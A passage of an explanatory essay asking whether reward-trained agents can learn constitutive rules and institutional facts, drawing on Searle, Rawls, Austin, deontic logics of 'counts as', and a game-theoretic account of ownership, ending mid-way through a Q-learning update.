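# Can agents trained by reward learn the rules that create institutional facts?

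## Constitutive rules, institutional facts and learning from reward

Some rules tell people how to behave in activities that would exist anyway. Others, which philosophers call constitutive rules, make an act count as something new. Under a committee's rules, for example, raising an arm counts as voting. The facts that constitutive rules make possible (that a motion has passed, that a contract is in force, that a piece of paper is money) are called institutional facts. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Whether such a program can learn constitutive rules depends a good deal on what "learn" means.

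Suppose the chair of a seven-member committee asks who is in favour of paying for a new roof. Four members raise a hand, and the motion passes. A minute later, one of the four raises the same arm in the same way out in the street. The two movements may be physically identical, but only the first helped commit the committee's money.

### Brute facts and institutional facts

The vocabulary goes back to Anscombe's *On Brute Facts* (1958), which asks what her owing the grocer money consists in. She ordered potatoes, he delivered them, and he sent a bill. She argued that her debt consists in just these facts, but only in the context of our institutions. The statement that she owes him money depends on the institution of buying and selling to be the kind of statement it is, but it does not describe that institution.

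Anscombe treats bruteness as relative. Carting potatoes to a house and leaving them there is brute relative to supplying someone with potatoes, which is in turn brute relative to being owed for them. *Anscombe on Brute Facts and Human Affairs* (Wiseman, 2020) describes "brute relative to" as a relation between facts and descriptions of human affairs. In the committee, the arm going up is brute relative to the vote, and the four votes are brute relative to the motion's having passed.

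The lower facts do not guarantee the higher one. Anscombe points out that if the order, the delivery and the bill were all part of an amateur film, there was no sale, even if she later eats the potatoes. People ordinarily don't need to look for such a special context, but they can't list all the possible ones in advance either, because a further context can always change the significance of the first. The committee might be rehearsing for a training video, with the usual people in the usual chairs. Anyone who wants to teach a machine when a raised hand counts as a vote faces the same difficulty.

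John Searle took over the term but, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), restricted it to facts that need no human institution at all, such as the sun's being 93 million miles from the earth. People need a language and a unit of length to state that fact, but the distance exists without them. "Brute fact" has this absolute sense below. Institutional facts still form a ladder similar to Anscombe's, because one can build on another. In Searle's *Constitutive Rules* (2018), uttering certain words counts as making a promise, certain promises count as undertaking a legal obligation, and certain obligations count as getting married.

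Institutional facts exist only because people accept them, but Searle holds that people can still be right or wrong about them. The paper in his hand is a $20 bill only because people accept it as one, but its being a $20 bill is not just his opinion. Likewise, a secretary who records five votes for the roof has made a mistake.

### Two kinds of rule

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguished two conceptions of rules while defending utilitarianism against objections about punishment and promising. On the summary conception, a rule summarizes what worked best in past cases. The cases exist before the rule, and a person may set it aside when following it would be a mistake. On the practice conception, rules define an activity, and the actions that belong to it cannot exist without them. Anyone can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood outside a game of baseball, but nobody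 can steal a base there, because whatever they do will "fail to count" as that action.

Rawls argued that a batter who asks for four strikes because four would be best on this occasion must be joking. One may propose that baseball adopt a four-strike rule, but one cannot weigh the three-strike rule case by case while batting. Rawls also insisted that people engaged in a practice do not merely behave "as if" they were obeying its rules; the rules must be publicly known and understood as definitive. A machine that keeps to a rule exactly as long as doing so earns reward seems to treat it as a rule of thumb, and a record of its behaviour shows only that it acts as if it were obeying the rule.

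Searle gave regulative and constitutive rules their current names. In a 1964 passage that García-Carpintero quotes in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, he separated rules of polite table behaviour, which regulate eating, from the rules of chess, which create the possibility of playing chess. He credited Rawls, although Lorini and Żełaniec, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, find a strikingly similar distinction in the earlier work of the Polish scholar Czesław Znamierowski. Hindriks recounts in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology* that by the time of *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle had given regulative rules the typical form "Do X" or "If Y, do X" and constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C".

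In the committee, a raised hand (X) counts as a vote for the motion (Y) when it belongs to a member and the chair has opened a count at a proper meeting (C). "Do not talk during the count" is a regulative rule because it governs talking, which people can do without any committee.

The Y term names a status, which brings rights, duties, permissions and authorisations, which Searle calls deontic powers. Once four hands have counted as four votes, the chair must declare the motion carried and the treasurer may pay the roofer. Searle holds that such powers give people reasons for acting that do not depend on what they want. If he has promised to write a paper, for example, he has a reason to write it whatever else he would like to do.

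Institutional power is the capacity to bring about an institutional fact by a recognised act. It differs from physical ability and from permission. A visitor in the room can raise an arm but has no power to vote by doing so. A member with a financial interest in the roofing firm may have the power to vote but be forbidden to use it.

### Breaking a rule and failing to perform the act

Regulative and constitutive rules differ in what happens when someone fails to meet them. A member who talks during the count breaks a regulative rule, but has still talked. If a visitor raises a hand, no vote is cast, because the constitutive rule counts only members' hands as votes. Likewise, a chess position that does not meet the definition of checkmate is not checkmate. Searle remarked in 1969, in a line that Hindriks cites, that it is hard to see how anyone could even violate the rule that defines it.

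J. L. Austin had analyzed such failures for acts that people perform by speaking, and he extended the analysis to every conventional act, spoken or not. In *How to Do Things with Words*, he says that there must be an accepted procedure, with suitable people and circumstances, and that the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If any of this is missing, the act misfires and is void. Austin imagines walking up to a ship, smashing the bottle against it and naming it the *Mr. Stalin* without having been appointed to do so, in which case the ship has not been named. Other conditions concern sincerity and later conduct. Austin calls a failure there an abuse, and the act still counts as performed, as when someone makes a promise with no intention of keeping it.

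A void act can nevertheless have effects, and it can break some other rule. The bigamist does not marry twice, Austin notes, but does commit bigamy. So the existence of a vote and the breach of a rule are separate matters, as the committee's cases show:

| Case | Is there a vote? | Has anyone broken a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A member raises a hand during the count | Yes | No |
| The same member raises a hand in the street | No | No |
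| A visitor raises a hand during the count | No | Only if the rules also forbid the gesture |
| A member with a financial interest raises a hand, and the rules forbid this without voiding the vote | Yes | Yes |
| The same member does so under rules that void the vote | No | Only if the rules also forbid the attempt |

The last two rows show that the wording of a rule may reveal little. Both committees could have the rule "Members with an interest may not vote", but they differ in whether the chair counts an interested member's raised hand.

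The test needs some care when applied to whole games. García-Carpintero points out that if breaking any constitutive rule of baseball meant the game was no longer baseball, then Gaylord Perry, a Hall of Fame pitcher widely believed to have thrown illegal spitballs throughout his career, was not playing baseball, and neither were his team-mates. Similarly, under United States chess rules, an illegal move stands if it is discovered only after each player has made ten more moves. García-Carpintero concludes that many constitutive rules are real prohibitions, which a player can break while still playing. His argument counts against treating every rule of a practice as a condition of taking part in it. It does not affect the narrower question of whether a particular act acquired a particular status, and "constitutive rule" has that narrower, counts-as sense below. Some critics reject the distinction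 altogether, and some legal theorists regard invalidity as another penalty.

### Learning from reward

In *Constitutive Rules*, Searle reports that he can train his dog to come when he calls and to follow other regulative rules, but cannot teach it to play chess or vote in elections. His explanation is that votes exist only insofar as somebody represents them as votes, which takes something close to a human language. He allows that the point is arguable and does not argue for it there. Training a dog with treats is a rough analogy for reinforcement learning, so his remark raises the question of whether agents trained by reward face the same limit.

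*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines its subject as learning to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. The learner has to try actions and see what follows, because nobody tells it which ones to take. The reward may come long after the action that led to it.

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. As Sutton and Barto set it out, time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a state *s*, a description of how things stand, and picks an action *a*. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward *r* and a new state *s′*. The function *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each outcome. A policy is the agent's way of choosing, a probability for each action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards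 with later ones discounted:

*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows its policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards.

The learner now has a seat on the committee. Three other members always vote for the roof, so the motion passes only if the learner raises its hand. The effort of raising a hand counts as a reward of −0.1. If the motion passes, a reward of 10 arrives one step later, when the roof is paid for. With γ at 0.9, that reward is worth 9 at the moment of choice. Raising a hand during the count therefore has a value of −0.1 + 9 = 8.9, while raising it in the street has a value of −0.1. Keeping it down has a value of 0 in both places. After enough trials, the learner will raise its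 hand in the meeting and keep it down outside, although the word "vote" appears nowhere in the calculation.

It may already be in the state, though. States can be raw sensor readings or abstract symbolic descriptions, and Sutton and Barto say that their book takes the state signal as given, the product of some earlier processing, and covers only what to do with it. If the designer supplies a state variable for "count open, learner is a member", much of the constitutive rule has been applied before learning begins, whereas a learner given camera images still has that work to do.

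Images alone may not be enough, either. A Markov state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose the learner's term of office ran out at midnight. The room looks the same as it did yesterday, but the learner's raised hand no longer counts as a vote, so no policy based only on the room's appearance can be right on both days. The state has to include some record of the term, either supplied by the designer or built up from the learner's memory. Institutional facts often depend in this way on past events, such as an election or a signature.

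To apply rules to a task, researchers add a labelling function. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) defines it as *L*: *S* → 2^*P*, which assigns each state in *S* a subset of *P*, a fixed set of statements. For the committee, *P* might contain "hand up", "count open" and "vote cast". A reward machine, a small automaton that takes the labels as input, can then give reward for a sequence of events, such as a vote followed by a payment. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) labels each combination of state, action and next state, which suits votes because a vote is an event.

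The labelling function, which maps states to statements, resembles "X counts as Y in context C", but its definition doesn't attach rights or duties to a label. It can label a coffee machine's location and a vote in the same way. The formalism also doesn't specify who defines the function. *Robust Reward Machine Learning* assumes a perfect labelling function, whereas *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) treats both the labelling function and the reward machine as unknown and tries to infer them from sequences of states.

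### Three senses of grasping a rule

Whether the learner on the committee has grasped the voting rule is at least three questions. The labels that follow mark working distinctions made for this report, and the literature has no settled terms for them.

**Conforming behaviour** is the weakest sense, in which the agent acts as the rule would lead it to act. The learner with the values 8.9 and −0.1 already does this in the cases it has encountered.

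**Status representation** requires more of the agent, which must keep track of the status separately from what triggers it and what follows from it. If the committee replaces the show of hands with paper slips, an agent that represents votes only has to learn that a slip now counts as a vote, and can keep what it knows about majorities, motions and payments, whereas an agent that has only attached values to arm movements may have to start again.

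**Acting on the status**, the strongest sense, means treating the status as a reason in itself and not only as a sign of reward. An agent that does this would give weight to the fact that a motion passed, even if the motion was against its interest and nothing it could gain or lose depended on complying. This applies Searle's idea of a desire-independent reason to a machine. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward and that the only purpose of values is to get more of it, which seems to rule out this sense. But they also describe reward as the basis for altering a policy, and a trained policy need not respond to the reward that shaped it.

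There are four views on how much of this an agent can learn from reward, and how much of it matters. On the incentive view, a constitutive rule summarises who gets what for doing what, so an agent that has learned which actions are rewarded has learned the rule. On the representation view, the agent must represent the status internally, or it will make mistakes once the triggers or the consequences change. Sceptics reply that institutional facts depend on language, shared acceptance and reasons independent of desire, none of which reward can supply. On the institutional view, officials or software outside the agent apply the rules, so the agent only has to learn how to deal with the results.

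## How logicians have formalised "counts as"

Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C" resembles a conditional (an if-then statement), so logicians have asked what follows from it. If a raised arm counts as a bid at an auction, does a raised right arm count as one? If a bid counts as an offer to buy, does the raised arm count as an offer to buy? People who know how auctions work can answer these questions easily, but an agent that has learned only a list of rewarded movements may not be able to. A good logic of "counts as" would supply the correct answers, which researchers could compare with the agent's.

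Logicians have developed several logics of "counts as", and these give different answers. Davide Grossi and Andrew Jones review them in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues. (Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission.) They trace this literature to a 1996 paper by Jones and Marek Sergot.

### A conditional for institutional power

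Jones and Sergot's *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* introduces a connective, ⇒ₛ. The formula A ⇒ₛ B means that A counts as B in the institution s, where A and B are statements such as "the arm goes up" and "there is a bid". The subscript names the institution, so the same movement can count as a bid in one institution and as nothing in another.

To analyse institutional power, they also needed a way to express who does what. They used an operator from the logic of action, in which EᵢA means that agent i brings it about that A. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, list its usual properties. If i brings it about that A, then A is true. Nobody brings about a logical truth, such as that it is raining or not raining. Someone who brings about A and also brings about B brings about both together. The formula for power combines the operator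 with the new connective:

Eᵢ A ⇒ₛ Eᵢ B

If i is Ann, a bidder, this could mean that Ann's raising her arm counts, in the auction, as her making a bid.

The formula implies neither permission nor physical ability. An employee of the auction house might have the power to bid but a duty not to. If Ann's arm is in plaster, her raising it would still count as a bid.

Jones and Sergot accepted four principles for the connective:

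- Logically equivalent statements can replace each other on either side.
- If A ⇒ₛ B and A ⇒ₛ C, then A ⇒ₛ (B and C).
- If A ⇒ₛ C and B ⇒ₛ C, then (A or B) ⇒ₛ C.
- If A ⇒ₛ B and B ⇒ₛ C, then A ⇒ₛ C.

The middle two principles fit how institutions attach several triggers and several consequences to one status. A raised arm, a nod and a telephone call may each count as a bid. The last principle, transitivity, lets one institutional fact build on another, as in Searle's progression from words to promises to obligations. Jones and Sergot took transitivity from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of action, which is about how people do one thing by doing another.

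These principles only produce further conditionals. To draw a conclusion when an arm actually goes up, Jones and Sergot added an operator Dₛ, where DₛA means that A is a constraint of the institution or, roughly, that A holds as far as the institution is concerned. Two more principles connect it with the conditional:

(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

(A ⇒ₛ B) → (A → DₛA)

The first principle makes every counts-as rule a constraint of the institution as well. The second makes whatever triggers one of its rules a fact for the institution too. Suppose Ann's arm is up (A) and this counts as a bid (B). The second principle gives DₛA, and the first gives Dₛ(A → B). Together these yield DₛB, by a standard rule that Dₛ obeys. Gabbay and colleagues' handbook calls this step institutional detachment. Its conclusion is DₛB rather than B, so the bid exists for the auction and perhaps for nobody else.

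### Two weddings

With an ordinary conditional, one can weaken what comes after "then" or add conditions to what comes after "if". Jones and Sergot's list includes neither inference, and they used weddings to show why neither should hold for "counts as".

Suppose a registrar's words "I pronounce you man and wife" count as a means of guaranteeing that a couple is married. In classical logic, "they are married" implies "they are married or Nixon is impeached". If "counts as" worked the same way, the registrar's words would also count as a means of guaranteeing that the couple is married or Nixon is impeached. Jones and Sergot call this conclusion bizarre (quoted in Sileno, Boer and van Engers, *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, 2018). The longer statement is true once the couple is married, but no rule of the institution makes it something a registrar can bring about. So A ⇒ₛ B must not imply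 A ⇒ₛ (B or C).

In the other example, i has the power to marry a couple by performing a ritual R, and j talks i into performing it. The couple is now married, but Jones and Sergot would not say that j had the power to marry them: "Institutional power is not transferable in that way." To see how added conditions would lead to the wrong result, write M for the marriage and start from Eᵢ R ⇒ₛ M. Adding a condition on the left gives

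(Eᵢ R and Eⱼ Eᵢ R) ⇒ₛ M

If j brings it about that i performs the ritual, then i performs it, so the statement in brackets is equivalent to Eⱼ Eᵢ R. Substituting it gives Eⱼ Eᵢ R ⇒ₛ M, which means that j's persuasion counts as marrying the couple.

Governatori and Rotolo reject added conditions for a different reason, which is that rules have exceptions. In their example, raising one hand may count as making a bid, but raising one hand and scratching one's head does not. In a more serious case from Gabbay and colleagues' handbook, an officer pronounces a couple married because they have threatened to kill him. In a defeasible logic, where some rules can override others, the rule "if the officer pronounces them married under threat of death, they are not married" overrides the rule "if the officer pronounces them married, they are married".

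The two objections concern different mistakes. When j persuades i, the marriage is valid, and the mistake is only about who had the power to perform it. When the bidder scratches his head, the mistake is to think he has made a bid. An agent could make either mistake without making the other.

Dₛ behaves like a standard necessity operator, so Dₛ(married) still implies Dₛ(married or Nixon is impeached). Jones and Sergot can accept this because their Dₛ covers every constraint that the institution recognises, including logical ones. Governatori and Rotolo want the operator to cover only institutional facts. They think the fact that someone has made a bid should not produce a further institutional fact that she has made a bid or drunk some water, so they favour a weaker operator.

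### Contexts as sets of possible worlds

Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, in *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, start from the idea that counts-as statements are forms of classification. If bicycles count as vehicles under a park's regulations, then every bicycle is a vehicle under those regulations, and a ban on vehicles applies to bicycles. They distinguish three readings of "X counts as Y in context C". The weakest covers any classification within a context, and the strongest covers only constitutive rules.

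All three use possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, so far as the available vocabulary can describe it. A context c is a set of possible worlds. [c]A means that A is true in every world in c, and [U]A means that A is true in every possible world. The arrow in A → B is the plain implication of propositional logic, which is false only where A is true and B is false. Gabbay and colleagues' handbook gives the definitions as follows.

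**Classificatory counts-as** is [c](A → B). Every world in the context in which A is true is one in which B is true.

**Proper classificatory counts-as** is the intermediate reading. It adds that the implication does not hold everywhere:

[c](A → B) and not [U](A → B)

The addition excludes trivial cases. A logical truth follows from anything, so on the first reading, raising an arm would count in any context as making it true that it is either raining or not raining.

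**Constitutive counts-as** brings in a set of rules, Γ, which defines the context. The implication A → B must be one of those rules, and it must fail somewhere outside the context. With ⋀Γ for all the rules taken together and −c for the worlds outside c, the definition of the context is

[c]⋀Γ and [−c]¬⋀Γ

The context c contains exactly the worlds in which all the rules are true. This reading reflects the idea that a rule is constitutive only as part of the set that makes the institution what it is.

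The handbook also describes an ascriptive reading, on which B has to be a new concept. The test is whether the implication can fail when the truth of B varies and everything else in a world stays fixed. If it can, the other facts did not already determine whether B was true. "A raised arm is a bid" passes the test, because facts about arms alone don't determine whether there is a bid.

### An auction with four worlds

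To illustrate the definitions, suppose the vocabulary has only two atomic statements, "arm raised" and "bid", which makes four worlds. The auction has one rule, "arm raised → bid".

| World | Arm raised? | Bid? | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| w₂ | Yes | No | No |
| w₃ | No | Yes | Yes |
| w₄ | No | No | Yes |

The rule "arm raised → bid" is false only in w₂, so the context consists of w₁, w₃ and w₄. The rule is true throughout this context, false in w₂, and part of the rule set, so a raised arm counts as a bid in the constitutive sense. The context includes w₃, where there is a bid but no raised arm, because the rule does not exclude other ways of bidding, such as by telephone.

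"Arm raised → arm raised" is a truth of logic that has nothing to do with auctions, so it is true in all four worlds. It meets the classificatory definition but fails the other two because there is no world in which it is false.

Now add a third statement, "right arm raised". Each of the two worlds with a raised arm splits into one with the right arm up and one with only the left arm up. The worlds without a raised arm do not split, because a raised right arm is a raised arm, so there are now six worlds. The rule excludes the two in which an arm is up and there is no bid. "Right arm raised → bid" is true in the remaining four and false in one of the excluded worlds, so it is a proper classification. It is not constitutive, because it is not in the rule set. It follows from the rule and the fact that a right arm is an arm.

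If "right arm raised → bid" were the only rule, the context would have five worlds, because a raised left arm without a bid would be possible. That would be a different auction, and a bidder could discover the difference by raising her left arm. If the auction house instead prints both rules, the rule about right arms is redundant, so the context is the same four worlds as before. But that rule is now constitutive, because it is in the set.

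Nobody could tell the one-rule book from the two-rule book by bidding or by watching other people bid. A learner that sees only outcomes could at best discover the context, and with it all the classifications that hold there. To find out which of them are constitutive rules, it would need to read the rule book or wait for the rules to change. If the house abolished the general rule, right arms would still count under the two-rule book but not under the one-rule book.

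The definition of a context also gives no way to recognise one. In the four-world version, w₁ and w₂ differ only in whether there is a bid, so someone who sees an arm go up cannot tell whether her world belongs to the context unless she already knows whether a bid has been made. The designer can add a statement, "lot open", and change the rule to "arm raised and lot open → bid". A wave in the street then fits within the context without being a bid. But the designer has to think of the condition, and Anscombe's amateur film suggests that there will always be another one to add.

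Gabbay and colleagues' handbook draws a related contrast between the two approaches. For Jones and Sergot, a raised arm and the rule together yield DₛB wherever the arm goes up, so A must include any conditions about time and place. For Grossi and colleagues, they yield B itself, without the operator Dₛ, but only on the further assumption that the rules hold in the world in question.

### Why the logics disagree

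The table compares Jones and Sergot's conditional with the first two readings of Grossi and colleagues. "Not always" means the inference is valid unless its conclusion would be true in every world.

| Inference | Jones and Sergot | Classificatory | Proper classificatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counts as A | No | Yes | No |
| Chaining: from "A counts as B" and "B counts as C" to "A counts as C" | Yes | Yes | Not always |
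| Strengthening the antecedent: from "A counts as B" to "A and C counts as B" | No | Yes | Not always |
| Weakening the consequent: from "A counts as B" to "A counts as B or C" | No | Yes | Not always |
| From "A counts as B" and "A counts as C" to "A counts as B and C" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From "A counts as C" and "B counts as C" to "A or B counts as C" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The constitutive reading has no column because a conclusion is constitutive only if it already belongs to the rule set. If the set contains "arm raised → bid" and "bid → offer to buy" but not "arm raised → offer to buy", the last is still true throughout the context, but as a derived classification.

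Chaining can fail on the proper reading when the chain leads back to where it started. If the auction has a second rule, "bid → arm raised", so that raising an arm is the only way to bid, the context shrinks to w₁ and w₄. Each rule fails somewhere outside the context, but chaining them gives "arm raised → arm raised", which fails nowhere. A more cautious form of chaining always works. If A counts as B, and A and B together count as C, then A counts as C, because A is true and C is false in any world where the second step fails.

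The proper reading does not block the Nixon inference, even though weakening the consequent is not valid in general under that reading. If we add "Nixon is impeached" to the vocabulary of the auction, "Arm raised → bid or Nixon is impeached" is true throughout the context and false in an excluded world with a raised arm, no bid and no impeachment. It is therefore a proper classification, and a raised arm counts as a bid or an impeachment. Similarly, raising an arm while scratching one's head counts as a bid, unless the rule itself makes an exception. The proper reading removes only conclusions that are trivially true. To block the Nixon inference within this family of definitions, one has to move up to the constitutive reading and check whether anybody put the disjunction among the rules.

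These results make sense if the logics describe different things. Whenever j talks i into performing the ritual, the couple ends up married, so the classification is correct. It would be wrong only as a description of j's powers, which are what Jones and Sergot wanted to formalise. There is a similar disagreement about contraposition. "Arm raised → bid" is equivalent to "no bid → no arm raised", so on the classificatory reading the absence of a bid counts as nobody having an arm raised. That is true of the worlds in the context, but it reverses how people act in an auction, where they bid by raising an arm.

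Classification also does not explain what puts a set of rules in force. Emiliano Lorini and colleagues (reviewed in the handbook by Gabbay and colleagues) replaced the context with what people accept when they act as members of an institution. In their definition, A counts as B in an institution if every group of its members accepts, as members, that A implies B, and some group in some institution does not accept it. This is closer to Searle's view that institutional facts depend on acceptance. But the definition supports much the same inferences as the proper reading, so adding acceptance does not by itself settle the disputes about chaining or added conditions.

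Despite these differences, the object-language logics that the handbook compares share three rules. Equivalent statements can replace each other. If X counts as Y and X counts as Z, then X counts as "Y and Z". If X counts as Z and Y counts as Z, then "X or Y" counts as Z.

### Acts, roles and what remains afterwards

None of the definitions so far represents change over time. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard add this in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* (2011) by treating an action as something that changes which statements are true. They divide atomic statements into physical and institutional ones. An agent can act directly only on physical statements, by making one true or false. Institutional statements change only when an action on another statement counts as an action on them.

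Herzig and colleagues distinguish causing from counting as. One physical action can cause another no matter who performs it. For example, anyone who pulls a trigger can cause a death. But an action counts as another only when someone performs it in a particular role. A priest's gestures during a wedding ceremony count as marrying the couple, while the same gestures by a guest would not.

Suppose Ann is a registered bidder, and raising an arm in that role counts as making a bid. To work out what happens when she raises her arm, we first check that she is physically able to. We then make "arm raised" true, along with any other physical effects. Finally, we go through Ann's roles and make the institutional changes that the rules attach to her action in each one. Here, that makes "bid" true. If a spectator raises an arm, only "arm raised" changes.

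Power, on this account, is the capability to achieve an institutional outcome by performing an available physical action. It therefore requires physical ability, which Jones and Sergot's formula does not, so Ann has no power to bid in this sense while her arm is in plaster. Permission is separate from power. In Herzig and colleagues' example, farmers draw water from several basins. A field's connection to a basin is a physical fact, while the farmer's permission to use the water is an institutional one. A police officer can withdraw everybody's permission by putting up a sign against pumping, but the fields stay connected to the basins.

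Such an update fits easily into a Markov decision process. The physical and institutional statements together describe the state, and the causal and counts-as rules both help determine the next state. A learner that knows only which states follow which actions does not need to distinguish the two kinds of rule. The difference would matter if Ann lost her registration, because her arm would still go up when she raised it but this would no longer affect the bidding. The logic can represent such a loss, because having a role is itself an institutional fact that actions can change. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent changes to the counts-as rules themselves. King, Dignum and Jonker study rules under which an act counts as changing another rule, even retroactively.

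Sileno and colleagues complain that the literature has mostly treated "counts as" as a way of sorting things into categories. They think this works well enough for "bikes count as vehicles" but less well for a bidder, whose bid can remain after she lowers her arm. In the four-world auction, lowering the arm leads from w₁ to either w₃, where the bid stands, or w₄, where it does not. Both worlds belong to the context, so the rule doesn't determine whether the bid stands. The logic of Herzig and colleagues does, because lowering an arm makes "arm raised" false and leaves "bid" true unless some rule gives the lowering a further effect.

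Sileno and colleagues go further and argue that no logical conditional fully captures the relation between brute and institutional facts. They argue that causation does not capture it either, because a cause and its effect belong to the same level of reality. They instead propose supervenience, a term philosophers have used for the relation between mind and body. Institutional facts supervene on brute facts if the institutional facts cannot change without some change in the brute facts. Sileno and colleagues compare this to how a painting constitutes its own beauty without defining or causing it.

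Supervenience is a plausible constraint on institutional facts, provided that the brute facts include time and history, such as the end of a term of office at midnight. But it does not specify which brute change goes with which institutional change, and a bidder needs to know this. Sileno and colleagues still use rules to specify it in their formal models, with implications for lasting classifications and before-and-after transitions for events. They describe their analysis as an initial direction. Their objection is strong against the idea that one timeless conditional could cover every case of "counts as", but weaker against formal rules in general.

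### What a learner would have to get right

Most reinforcement learners do not write formulas. For such an agent, respecting an inference can only mean that its behaviour fits the conclusion whenever it fits the premises. If the logics are right, a learner at the auction would have to meet the following requirements:

1. **Equivalent triggers.** It treats two descriptions of the same trigger alike. This is easy for a program that reads a fixed list of sensor values, and harder for one that reads the rules in ordinary prose.
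2. **Pooled triggers.** If a raised arm and a nod each count as a bid, it expects a bid when it knows only that somebody did one or the other.
3. **Combined consequences.** If a bid counts both as an offer to buy and as acceptance of the conditions of sale, it expects both from a single raised arm.
4. **Chains.** Having learned that a raised arm counts as a bid and that a bid counts as an offer, it acts as though the arm had made an offer. Jones and Sergot require this, and so does the proper reading unless the result is trivial. Herzig and colleagues leave it open for chains of counts-as rules, but they do require that if one action causes a second, and the second counts as a third, then the first counts as the third.
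5. **Special cases and exceptions.** It extends the rule to right arms without further training, but not to a case that a more specific rule excludes. The classificatory logic supports the extension without any exceptions, while Governatori and Rotolo would allow it only until a defeating rule applies.
6. **The right agent.** If it prompts a registered bidder to raise an arm, it treats the bid as that bidder's and not as its own.
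7. **Direction.** It does not conclude from a bid that somebody raised an arm, since the bid may have come by telephone.
8. **Persistence.** It treats the bid as standing after the arm has gone down, until something happens that the rules count as cancelling it.
9. **Power, permission and ability.** It expects a valid bid from a registered bidder who was forbidden to make one, and no bid from a spectator who was free to wave.

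The ban on weakening the consequent is missing because it is hard to see how behaviour could reveal a violation. When someone raises an arm, an agent's choices may show that it expects a bid, but they will hardly show whether it also thinks that raising an arm achieves "a bid or an impeachment". One could ask that only of an agent that states rules in words.

A learner that stored a separate value for every movement in every situation could meet all the requirements on the list in cases it had practised. The requirements become informative when training covers the premises but leaves out the conclusion. To test chains, one could reward an agent in some episodes for raising an arm to make a bid and in others for using a bid to make an offer, then check what it does the first time it needs to make an offer and can only raise an arm.

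## The view that incentives are all there is to learn

A learner that raises an arm the first time it needs to make an offer seems to have understood something about bids. According to the incentive view, it has worked out what raising an arm leads to and whether that benefits it, and there is nothing more about bids to understand. People who hold this view accept that money, property and promises exist. They think that saying who has reason to do what, and when, fully describes an institution, and that words like "owner" and "bid" are abbreviations for parts of that description.

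The view comes in two versions. Hindriks and Guala, in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, try to reduce constitutive rules to regulative ones. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *What is Money?*, try to define institutional facts by the actions that people have incentives to perform. Both arguments carry over to agents trained by reward, though neither paper is about machines.

### A game about land

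Hindriks and Guala start with two people who could both use the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get nothing. If both stay off it, nobody fights but the land goes to waste. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2 uses | Player 2 abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 abstains** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

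In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In one equilibrium of this game, Player 1 uses the land and Player 2 abstains, and in another they do the reverse. But the players are identical, so the table doesn't determine which of them should get the 2. If each decides by tossing a private coin, they average only 1, because they fight a quarter of the time and waste the land another quarter.

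They can do better by taking into account who got there first, which is not in the table. The rule is to use the land if you are first and abstain if you are second. If the other player follows this rule and you are first, using the land gives you 2 and abstaining gives you 1. If you are second, abstaining gives you 1 and using the land gives you 0. So neither player can gain by breaking the rule while the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players tie their strategies to a shared signal. A player who is first with probability *p* averages 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, which is 1.5 for someone who is first half the time and 1 for someone who is always second.

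The opposite rule, "use if second, abstain if first", passes the same test and gives the same average. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks describe a similar case, in which two peoples divide a valley along a dry river bed, and point out that the weather or the day of the week could also have served as the signal. Game theory does not explain why people settle on one signal and not another, so Guala and Hindriks turn to history and psychology to explain it.

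### Adding the word "owner"

To the players, the equilibrium looks like a pair of regulative rules about when to use the land. Hindriks and Guala summarise these as a single rule: whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use. They then split the rule in two by putting a new word in the middle:

- **Base rule:** Whoever first occupies a piece of land is its owner.
- **Status rule:** The owner of a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use.

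The constitutive rule combines the rule that first occupation counts as ownership with a status rule that spells out what ownership involves. (The asterisk in "owner*" marks the difference from real owners, who can do more, such as sell.) Deleting "owner*" and joining the two parts gives the original rule back.

To show that adding the word "owner" changes nothing, Hindriks and Guala borrow two tests for a rigorous definition from the logician Nuel Belnap. The new word must be replaceable with old ones, and the definition must not allow new conclusions that do not contain the word. "Owner" passes both tests, and people who follow the base and status rules behave exactly like people who follow the original rule. Hindriks and Guala conclude that constitutive rules are regulative rules with names added.

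The names save effort by reducing the number of rules we need. If there are three ways to acquire land and four things that an owner may do with it, we need twelve rules without the word "owner" but only seven with it. Guala and Hindriks observe that the institution of driving on the left has no special name, and suggest that it is too simple to need one.

### What a learner would find out

Now let one player be a reinforcement learner that sees only "first" or "second". Each round lasts one step, so the value of an action is just its expected reward. A standard way to learn it is to start every value at 0 and, after each round, move the value of the chosen action part of the way towards the reward received:

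*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

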